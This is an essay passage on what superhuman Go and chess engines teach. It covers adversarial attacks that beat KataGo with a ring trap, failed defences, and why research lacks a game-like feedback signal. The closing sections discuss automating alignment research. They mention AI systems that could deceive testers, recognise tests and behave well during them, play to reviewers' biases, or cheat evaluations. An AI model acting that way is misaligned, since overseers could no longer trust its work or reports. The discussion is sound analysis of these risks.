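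Professionals now maintain more tension than they did before AlphaGo, nearly as much as Leela Zero does. A general gain in skill does not easily explain this change, because stronger human players usually create less tension. Maintaining tension is also harder to copy than a corner sequence, since it depends on how a player handles the whole board over 200 moves. The study therefore gives some reason to think that players learned more than just openings from the engines.

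But the rise in tension began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that this coincides with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which were much weaker than professionals. Even the 2015 release of Crazy Stone had no visible effect on professionals' moves, so other changes in professional Go probably account for part of the trend. Tension also doesn't measure the quality of play. The popular new openings may leave more corners unsettled, which would raise the tension of the whole game even if nobody's judgment had changed.

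### Chess players and their computers

Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference in access to study how players trained with them. It covers more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

Gaessler and Piezunka used difference-in-differences to compare how results changed in Western Europe and the Soviet Union around 1977 and 1989. This method removes any influence that affected both regions equally. Western European players improved from 1977, and Soviet players partly caught up after 1989, once they had computers too. An unrelated Western advantage would not explain the Soviet gain. However, the Soviet Union was also falling apart at the time, and its players gained new freedom to travel and compete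 abroad, which may also have improved their results.

The computers of that period were weaker than the best players, and the people who benefited were those the computers could beat. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers served mainly as practice partners for players who lacked human ones. They were imperfect substitutes, because players who trained with them did not learn to exploit human opponents' mistakes.

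These machines had hand-written evaluations, so players can evidently improve with a program that has no learned judgment. Some of the improvement in Go may likewise come from having an always-available opponent and immediate feedback. Crazy Stone did not improve professionals' play, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for players who already had strong opponents.

More recent chess studies show two waves of improvement. Bilalic and Vaci, in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analyzed 2.8 million decisions by elite players over four decades. Play improved substantially when personal computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, and again with neural-network engines. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2026), in *Computers and chess masters*, extended the analysis to 11.6 million decisions. The engines in the first wave were hand-written programs, and players also gained access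 to online opponents in that period. If learned judgment adds something that older programs could not teach, the effect would have to appear in the second wave. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether players improved because the new engines were stronger or because they were a different kind of engine.

Who benefits most is still unclear. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied classical chess, in which players have hours for a game. Their results suggest that players at every level adopted the technology and that lower-rated players gained more. Ratings alone can miss such gains, because a rating only compares players with one another and would not change if everyone improved by the same amount.

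Riedl and Bogert (2024), by contrast, found that access to engine feedback widened the gap between strong and weak chess players. It also made play less diverse. They studied 403,010 games by 52,251 players on the chess website Lichess between 2017 and 2023. They tracked the same people over time and used 42 updates to the website to help separate the effect of feedback from differences between players who seek it and those who don't. Evidence from professional Go points both ways on inequality, as the weaker professionals improved their opening moves more while the stronger ones adopted the new sequences more completely. Players of any level can memorise a sequence, but they need skill to learn more than that from an engine.

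### What players can explain

Players sometimes work out the reasons behind an engine's moves, as Baker and Fan Hui did for the early corner invasion. Nordic Go Dojo's *How should we learn from the AI?* recommends looking for such explanations. Its author first reviews his games without an engine and makes his own predictions, and he advises students to ask which kinds of whole-board position call for a similar sequence. The method is difficult because the engine, in effect, only rates a move as good or bad.

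According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, many professionals train every day by reproducing KataGo's moves instead of developing a style of their own. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the engine's move more than 37 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much he understands, since some of those moves would be obvious to any professional and some of his other moves may be just as good as the engine's.

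In 2026 Shin played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two, as Lantz describes in *Go Lives*. The result is impressive against an engine that strong, but it can't show how much of his strength Shin owes to training with engines, because no professional played a comparable match before such training began.

Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, says in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026) that top players have not yet deduced the general principles behind the engines' moves. If she is right, they have studied these moves for years without finding a way to state what makes them good. This is some evidence that the judgment is inarticulable, but few of them were trying to write it down, because tournaments reward winning moves whether or not anyone can explain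 them.

Engines may even have discouraged the attempt by devaluing the discussions in which professionals had to give one another reasons. In an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin said that players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves had been mistakes. Those discussions have become "almost meaningless", he said, now that an engine shows the winning chance after every move.

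## Positions in which superhuman engines fail

Go players are usually right to trust an engine's winning percentage. In some positions, however, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99 percent when it is about to lose a large part of the board, and someone who has played for a few months could see why. Lee Sedol's move 78 had already shown that a strong engine can mishandle a winning position. Researchers have since trained programs to find such failures.

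### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning. In ordinary self-play an engine learns from both sides' moves, but the attacker learned only from its own, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's own policy network. This required the ability to run that network on any position, but not access to its weights. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions, and then against KataGo with more search, advancing as it started to win.

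The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory and won by passing when KataGo passed before capturing them. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's network playing without search, but the trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 search visits per move. These wins are weak evidence about KataGo's judgment, because human players would agree to remove the hopeless stones.

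Wang and colleagues then blocked the loophole with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker against the protected engine. This one won by capturing stones. It also beat the unprotected KataGo, at every level of search they tried:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
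| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and its training took 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

The attacker is a very weak Go player, although its score of 97.3 percent against KataGo would put it about 620 Elo points higher by the rating formula. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and beginners beat the attacker. A single rating for each player cannot represent these results, and they could not be predicted from KataGo's high rating.

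### The encircled group

In Go, a player captures an opponent's group by filling the last empty point next to it. Until then, the group's owner can often save it by connecting it to another group or by capturing some of the stones around it.

The attacker first places a small group of stones where KataGo can easily surround it. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the small group looks lost. The attacker then slowly builds a second wall around the ring. If KataGo does nothing, the attacker eventually fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group, which would give the ring more room.

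In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The attacker started the small group at move 20 and began the outer wall at move 74. For more than a hundred moves, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move but never played one. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

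People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, but Pelrine beat Leela Zero as well. Other players have since used the ring against several more top engines.

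The researchers also looked for the mistake inside KataGo's network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The difference did not affect any group's safety or the best next move, and it changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. The activations differed most clearly in a few places about two-thirds of the way through the network. Later training on ring positions changed the activations in the same places.

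David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe. It might pass a count of empty points from each stone to its neighbours. In a line of stones the count would stop at the end, but in a ring it could return to where it started and include the same points again, making the group look safer than it is. This mechanism is only a guess, but it would explain why closing the ring changes the network's evaluation so much when it hardly affects the game.

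### Why more search helps only partly

Wang and colleagues collected ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. When they raised the search to 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But these positions came from games by an earlier attacker, which had trained against less search. The fully trained attacker set its traps further ahead. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

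Search corrects a network's error about a position only when it reaches later positions that the network evaluates more accurately. Here the network is wrong about nearly every position leading to the capture, so the search keeps rating a losing line as good until it comes close to the capture.

Leela Chess Zero, which uses the same kind of search, has a related problem. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes positions in which its policy network overlooks a crucial move in a forced checkmate, and its search can fail to find the move even after a long time. Conventional chess engines use an older search method that does not depend on learned priors to pick out promising moves, and they would typically find the checkmate almost instantly. For some blind spots, then, changing the search method works better than searching longer.

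### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games to start from hand-picked ring positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether it could also beat new attackers, and tried two further defences of their own.

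In one defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and KataGo in turn for nine rounds. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. In the other defence, they changed the type of network. KataGo and the other engines known to have the weakness use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which combine each point on the board with its near neighbours, layer after layer. This could encourage a local method like the one Wu suspects. They therefore trained a new engine by self-play with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the new engine reached the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

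The table shows how often attackers trained against each defended engine won.

| Defence | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

All four of these attackers still used a ring, but they varied its size or the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, who can capture the inner group in every case. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

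Another attacker led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This weakness did not involve rings. The attacker won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, although KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

The nine rounds of training did help. A new attacker won 81 percent of its games against the resulting engine at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. However, the training also made the engine weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66 percent of its games against the original KataGo, which puts it about 115 Elo points behind.

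Since the vision transformer also failed, convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An engine that plays only itself faces an opponent that makes the same mistake, so neither side sets the trap or loses by ignoring it. The result of each game is perfectly reliable, but it can correct only the mistakes that lose games in training.

The newest KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, and the versions people use in 2026 may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues also mention that other researchers found a network combining convolution with a transformer more resistant to ring positions, but still vulnerable.

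### Unfamiliar positions in chess

Chess960 is chess with the back-row pieces shuffled at the start. The aim is the same, but memorised openings are of little use, so a network that had learned only general principles should lose little strength.

The clearest sign of a large loss of playing strength comes from the searchless networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that one of them had a Lichess rating of 2,054 against bots in standard chess and 1,539 in Chess960. That network had 9 million weights, though, and was much weaker than the 270-million-weight network that reached grandmaster level against humans. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* states that the large network falls close to amateur level in Chess960, but it cites Ruoss and colleagues, who tested only the small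 network in Chess960.

Lomasov and colleagues measured how well concepts can be read from the large network's activations. They fitted probes on standard positions and applied them to 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. With their best method, accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) and from 77 to 73 percent for control of the centre. They summarize the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but their results for individual concepts and methods fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points.

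The paper's evidence is too weak to support its conclusion that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. A probe fitted on one set of positions may work less well on another because the network stores the concept somewhat differently there, even if the network still uses it.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* measured playing strength directly, using another network of 270 million weights that was a much weaker player. It competed against five versions of Stockfish, all set to play badly, and came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. It finished 115 Elo points above the middle version of Stockfish in standard chess and 124 below it in Chess960, a relative loss of about 240 points, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. The network still chose a legal move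 99.4 percent of the time, so the rules it had learned carried over.

Against people and bots on Lichess, the same network's ratings were almost equal, at 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. The two scales are not quite the same, since the network's rating was better than 48.5 percent of players in standard chess and 42.9 percent in Chess960. Even so, its performance fell much less against these opponents than against Stockfish. The paper attributes this to Stockfish searching in the same way from any starting position, whereas human opponents also depend on familiar patterns and openings. If that is right, people play worse in Chess960 for much the same reason as the network.

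Fortresses in chess are a closer parallel to the ring. In the Penrose position, White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks and three bishops. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind blocked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light ones. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a variant, with extra black pawns in place of two bishops, that Stockfish does not recognise as a draw. One example can't show how often engines misjudge fortresses, but the draw takes only a sentence to explain.

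### What the failures say about the judgment

A person who has seen the ring position can state the rule that KataGo lacks: a player whose ring of stones is being surrounded from outside should capture the group in the middle before the ring is captured. A novice who hears this rule can use it in the next game. KataGo can't learn from a verbal rule, so Wu had to train it by having it play from relevant positions, and it learned something narrower than the rule.

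A system can have judgment that nobody wrote down, use it to beat every human, and still miss something simple. Its results in ordinary games cannot rule this out, because a system that misjudges the safety of groups only when they form a ring will win the same games as one that always judges safety correctly, as long as nobody builds a ring. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. If KataGo's method of judging safety had been written down, a reader could have tried it on a ring and noticed the error.

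Human experts have blind spots as well. Go teachers warned against the early corner invasion for generations until AlphaGo showed that it worked. Tseng and colleagues call an engine robust in the human sense only if an ordinary skilled player could never take over a game the engine was about to lose and save it. The engines fail this test, but professionals would constantly fail the reverse test, because an engine could take over almost any of their games and improve the result. Nobody has trained an attacker against a frozen copy of a human champion. A champion who lost a ring of stones once would think about the loss and probably avoid another, whereas the KataGo in these experiments could not learn between games.

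This reply is a fair defence of the engines' overall skill, since their judgment is still expert judgment, just as a professional's was before 2016. But the two kinds of error differ, because only a stronger player could expose the professionals' mistake about the corner, whereas a beginner can see what is wrong with KataGo's ring. People who rely on an engine therefore cannot assume that it will get easy cases right just because it gets hard ones right.

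More training may eventually remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go engine against any one attack took little computing, and they think that training it against a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully secure. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds. The attackers could find them only because they could play KataGo as often as they needed to, and the score at the end of each game showed whether they had succeeded.

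## Why research has no cheap simulator and no clear win signal

Few researchers get to practise the way KataGo's attackers did. Psychologists who study human experts have identified when practice leads to sound judgment, and their findings help show what research lacks.

### When practice produces sound intuition

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get accurate and reliable feedback. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on an education blog, gives Hogarth's example of a meteorologist, who has plenty of data for her forecasts and knows by the next day whether it rained. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or biased, so practice can strengthen a wrong intuition.

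One of Hogarth's examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients. The feedback was clear, but he was causing the illness he predicted.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) compare their opposed schools of psychology. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can see indicate what will happen, and the expert needs prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise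 in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise appears only under particular conditions.

A regular environment can still involve luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because better bets reliably improve a player's chances. Long-term political forecasting lacks this regularity. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, experts' forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, since a wrong intuition can feel as compelling as a right one.

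Kahneman and Klein also describe a case in which researchers put into words a judgment that the experts themselves could not explain. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell which infants were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then wrote a training programme for new nurses.

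An interviewer might have less success with a chess master, who by one estimate recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Each pattern may be easy to describe, but nobody could use a list that long as advice.

In their first study together, in 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics and research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various psychology experiments. The experts followed their intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules that would have given better answers. Experience may have failed to correct them because a researcher whose experiment fails often can't tell whether the sample was too small or the idea was wrong.

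### What the games supplied

Go and chess are about as easy to simulate and score as any activity could be. The engines had exact rules, full information about the position, millions of trials that each took little compute, an undisputed final result, and an opponent that improved as they did.

The rules of Go and chess are exact, so a program can work out the position after any move without error, and self-play is practice at the real game. Physicists know the equations for many systems, but solving them often takes too much computation, and biologists have no complete set of rules for a cell. A researcher's options also aren't fixed, since she can build a new instrument or decide that she is asking the wrong question.

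Go and chess players see the whole board, whereas researchers work from noisy measurements and often don't know what other groups have tried, because many failed experiments go unpublished. Systems can still learn when information is hidden, as they have in poker, but they need more trials to separate skill from luck.

Anyone who knows a game's rules will agree on who won. An experiment can also have a clear result, but that doesn't show whether it was worth doing. Other laboratories may fail to reproduce a celebrated finding, or a neglected one may prove important years later. Citation counts are available sooner, but they measure attention rather than importance.

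In self-play, the engine always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and each result carries information. The games also get harder as it improves. Research problems do not adjust to the researcher's skill, and a beginner who picks one that nobody can yet solve may fail for years without learning much about how to choose problems. A good supervisor partly makes up for this by giving students problems they can just about manage.

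Rival groups and referees also look for mistakes, and they may get better at it over time. A referee from another school of thought may notice an error that a researcher and her colleagues all make. Self-play can miss such shared errors, as it did when KataGo's usual opponent had the same blind spot about rings.

### Counting the trials

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, or 19 games a second. Silver and colleagues report that after 36 hours, or about 2.5 million games at the average rate, it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. The longer run that produced the final engine took about 40 days and 29 million games.

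A researcher who finishes two projects a year for forty years would complete 80 projects. AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about four seconds, and its 29 million games correspond to more than 360,000 such careers. A field of 10,000 such researchers would finish 20,000 projects a year and need over 120 years to match the first 2.5 million games.

These numbers matter because, in research as in Go, a single result is weak evidence about the choices that led to it. If a certain way of choosing problems raised a project's chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard would require comparing about 1,600 projects chosen this way with 1,600 others. Those 3,200 projects would be the output of 40 careers, whereas AlphaGo Zero played 3,200 games in less than three minutes.

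Feedback in research is also slow. If it takes five years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, a forty-year career allows only eight rounds of choosing a problem and learning from the result. Running more projects at once produces more results per round, but it doesn't shorten the rounds. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero's training procedure adjusted the network's weights 700,000 times in its first three days.

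Counting only whole projects makes research look harder to learn than it is. A project involves thousands of smaller decisions, and many get quick feedback, such as a program crashing or a sample turning out to be contaminated. Kahneman and Klein found that experts in most professions are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

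Researchers are probably better at judging whether an instrument is working than at judging which problems will matter in ten years. AI systems could learn to judge instruments from practice, much as the engines learned Go. But the argument from the engines concerns research taste, which includes choosing problems, and feedback is slowest for that choice.

### More hypotheses than tests

Recent evidence suggests testing already holds research back. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk.

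The survey relies on scientists' own impressions. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that it recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog also doesn't show that the new hypotheses are good. In Gamble's (2026) interview *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says the hypotheses' quality was not assessed, though he suspects many are worth considering.

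Testing holds researchers back more in some fields than in others. Codreanu points out that mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but researchers checking a predicted protein function have to make the protein and test it in a living system. Researchers in computational fields can do everything on a computer, though they still have to pay for large simulations and find good data. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

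A large part of research judgment is choosing among plausible hypotheses when there are too many to test. A laboratory learns only about the hypotheses it picks, so if it rejects a good one, it may never find out, whereas an engine that passes over a good move can try it in another game. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help by scoring hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and expected value, but the hard part is deciding how much weight to give each criterion.

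Some scientists already ask AI for this sort of judgment. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they often ask the model to propose what to investigate. About half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. One likely reason is that safer projects are easier to finish and check.

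### Four kinds of research

The table compares four kinds of research. Its costs and times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and individual projects can fall well outside them. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Conceptual alignment work covers the parts that nobody can yet test by experiment, such as arguments about how a future system might go wrong.

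| Research | Cost per trial | Time to a verdict | Who or what gives it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | cents to dollars of computing per check | seconds to hours | a proof-checking program | prove an easier statement than the intended one |
| Machine-learning experiments | a few dollars to millions | minutes to months | a score on a test | tune the system to the test, or train it on the answers |
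| Laboratory biology | hundreds of dollars to millions | days to years | measurements, then other laboratories | repeat or reanalyze until a result looks significant |
| Conceptual AI alignment work | weeks or months of a researcher's time | months for an opinion; the true answer may come too late | other researchers | write what reviewers find persuasive |

Formal proof is the closest to the games. The rules are exact, checking a proof takes little compute, and a completed proof is either valid or not. This gives a clear win signal for proving a theorem, but not for choosing which theorem is worth proving. The next two rows have a similar gap. A machine-learning experiment, for example, can show that a change improved a test score without showing that the test measures anything important.

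The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research in a similar way. In "number-go-up" research, people mainly ask whether a measurement improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this. In normal science, people ask less precise questions, such as whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, but new data keep constraining the answers. He groups mathematics with normal science because people are good at checking it. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue.

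Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future do count. People disagree more and for longer in these fields, which suggests that argument alone is a weak test.

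### Methods for systems that do not exist yet

Alignment researchers want methods that will work on AI systems more capable than today's, but they can test those methods only on the systems they have. They need to know whether a method will work on the more capable systems before anyone relies on it. As Carlsmith says of forecasting, there is often a true answer, but nobody has access to it when they have to judge the work.

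Suppose a method for catching AI systems that deceive their users works in all 300 tests on current systems. If those tests are a random sample of the cases the method will face, its failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But a more capable system would not come from the same population. It might deceive people in new ways, or recognise a test and behave well during it. Running 3,000 tests would make the estimate for current systems ten times tighter, but researchers would still be guessing how well the method would work on future ones.

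Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, cites a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues that separates the setting in which people learn from the one in which they use what they have learned. An environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they don't. Alignment is wicked in this more precise sense, because researchers learn from current systems and have to apply the lessons to later ones. KataGo, which had practised only against itself, is an example of how badly a mismatch can hurt performance.

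Carlsmith describes three ways in which automated alignment research could go wrong when people can't evaluate it well. An AI system could play to its reviewers' biases, cheat in a way that earns a good evaluation, or produce work that reviewers don't know what to make of. Training on reviewers' approval can cause the first two, because the system learns to do whatever reviewers approve of.

Reviewers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so even the standard for top work is uncertain. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without intending to sabotage the work.

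Research on making AI more capable faces some of the same difficulties, but its mistakes are usually easier to recover from. If a training run fails, the company can try again. A flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe may cause a catastrophe, and Carlsmith warns that there might then be no second attempt. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay adds that developers can ultimately check capabilities against revenue, while alignment has no comparable measure.

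Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because much alignment research is experimental. Researchers can inspect every part of a network, alter it and rerun the experiment at the speed of a computer, which biologists can't do with a brain. He proposes automating this experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could take recent results in string theory that an AI system hasn't seen, and test whether physicists from other specialties can reach them with the system's help. If they can, the same procedure might help people judge alignment arguments they couldn't evaluate alone.

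Researchers could also train a system on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how well it will do on problems they can't check. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the next step in difficulty resembles the last. Carlsmith acknowledges that the approach fails if the system deliberately misleads its testers. Some conceptual questions become testable as AI improves. For example, researchers once had only theoretical arguments about whether a system might pretend to share its developers' goals, but they can now run experiments on the question.

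### The case for learning from experience

The best-known argument that AI can learn research judgment by practice comes from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems will surpass human knowledge only by acting in the world and learning from what happens.

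Silver and Sutton object to training on human approval because it limits a system to ideas its raters already appreciate. Professionals grading AlphaGo's moves during the game, for example, might well have marked down Move 37. They want systems to learn instead from "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. A system looking for stronger materials could be rewarded for tensile strength in a simulator, and one trying to reduce global warming could use measurements of carbon dioxide.

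In their view, research offers plenty of signals, such as error rates, costs, yields and energy use. A neural network could combine these measurements into a reward that fits a user's goal, and the user could correct the reward when it leads to bad results. The system would also keep learning for months or years, as a scientist does, so it could use results that arrive late. In mathematics, practice has already reached the scale seen in Go and chess. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more.

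This answers part of the objection from wicked environments. If an experiment shows that a material is stronger, the system has learned something no human reviewer needed to know in advance. But measuring tensile strength doesn't show whether a stronger material was the right thing to look for. Silver and Sutton leave such choices to the user, whose satisfaction would shape the reward. The decisions that are hardest to check then depend on human judgment again, though the user can at least judge actual consequences instead of a proposal.

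Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems did not extend to open-ended problems with many loosely defined rewards. They think systems can now take on such problems because newer ones can use computers, write programs and reason about a wide range of subjects. They also accept that learning from physical experience takes time. For example, drug trials cannot be completed overnight, even if AI helps to design the drug.

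### Learned simulators

If nobody can write a simulator for a field, an AI system might learn one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learned its own model, MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero had to learn to predict what would follow each move it considered, whereas AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the resulting position.

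MuZero first turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, a second part of the network produces the next hidden state and predicts any immediate reward. A third part produces priors and a value estimate from each hidden state, and the search uses these as AlphaZero's does. The hidden states don't have to describe the board, as long as they lead to good predictions. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

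l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the current position and the five moves after it. At each step k, MuZero predicts the reward r, the value v and the priors p, and the functions lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure the errors in these predictions. The target u is the reward the game gave, and the target π is the set of probabilities from the search. In board games, z is the final result.

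MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. In Go, it played as well as a program with a perfect simulator even when each search lasted ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training. A learned simulator can therefore be accurate enough for demanding planning.

MuZero learned its simulator from the real games, which supplied the rewards and outcomes it trained on. For its best Atari results, it used 20 billion frames of each game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the usual 60 frames a second. A version that reused old experience used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. On a scale where human testers score 100 percent, its median score was 731 percent, compared with 2,041 percent for the version with more data. Even so, a laboratory could rarely run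 its experiments continuously for 39 days and get a result 60 times a second.

Searching longer also helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the Atari gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari. Errors in a model can be especially harmful when a system uses it to choose a plan, because the plans that look best include those whose value the model overestimates. KataGo's search had this problem with rings. A learned simulator should work best for experiments similar to many that people have already run, but researchers often want judgment most when trying something new.

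### People who learn from few projects

Human researchers are the strongest evidence that sound judgment doesn't require millions of trials, since no scientist gets that many. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians, astronomers and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists.

People also learn Go and chess from far fewer games than engines do. By one estimate, a chess master practises for about 10,000 hours, which is 10,000 games at an hour each. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it overtook the engine that had beaten Lee Sedol. Scientists also learn from other people's projects, by reading papers and listening to supervisors explain why an idea won't work. A language model can read far more papers than any scientist, so it might need only modest practice of its own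 to acquire research judgment.

This is a good reason to think that research judgment doesn't require millions of trials, but it also makes the engines less relevant, because AlphaGo Zero read nothing and learned entirely from its own games. Shanteau's list also doesn't show which parts of their work physicists are good at. They may be experts at solving problems with known answers but not much better than chance at predicting which new problems will prove fruitful. The statisticians were also experts, yet they chose poor sample sizes.

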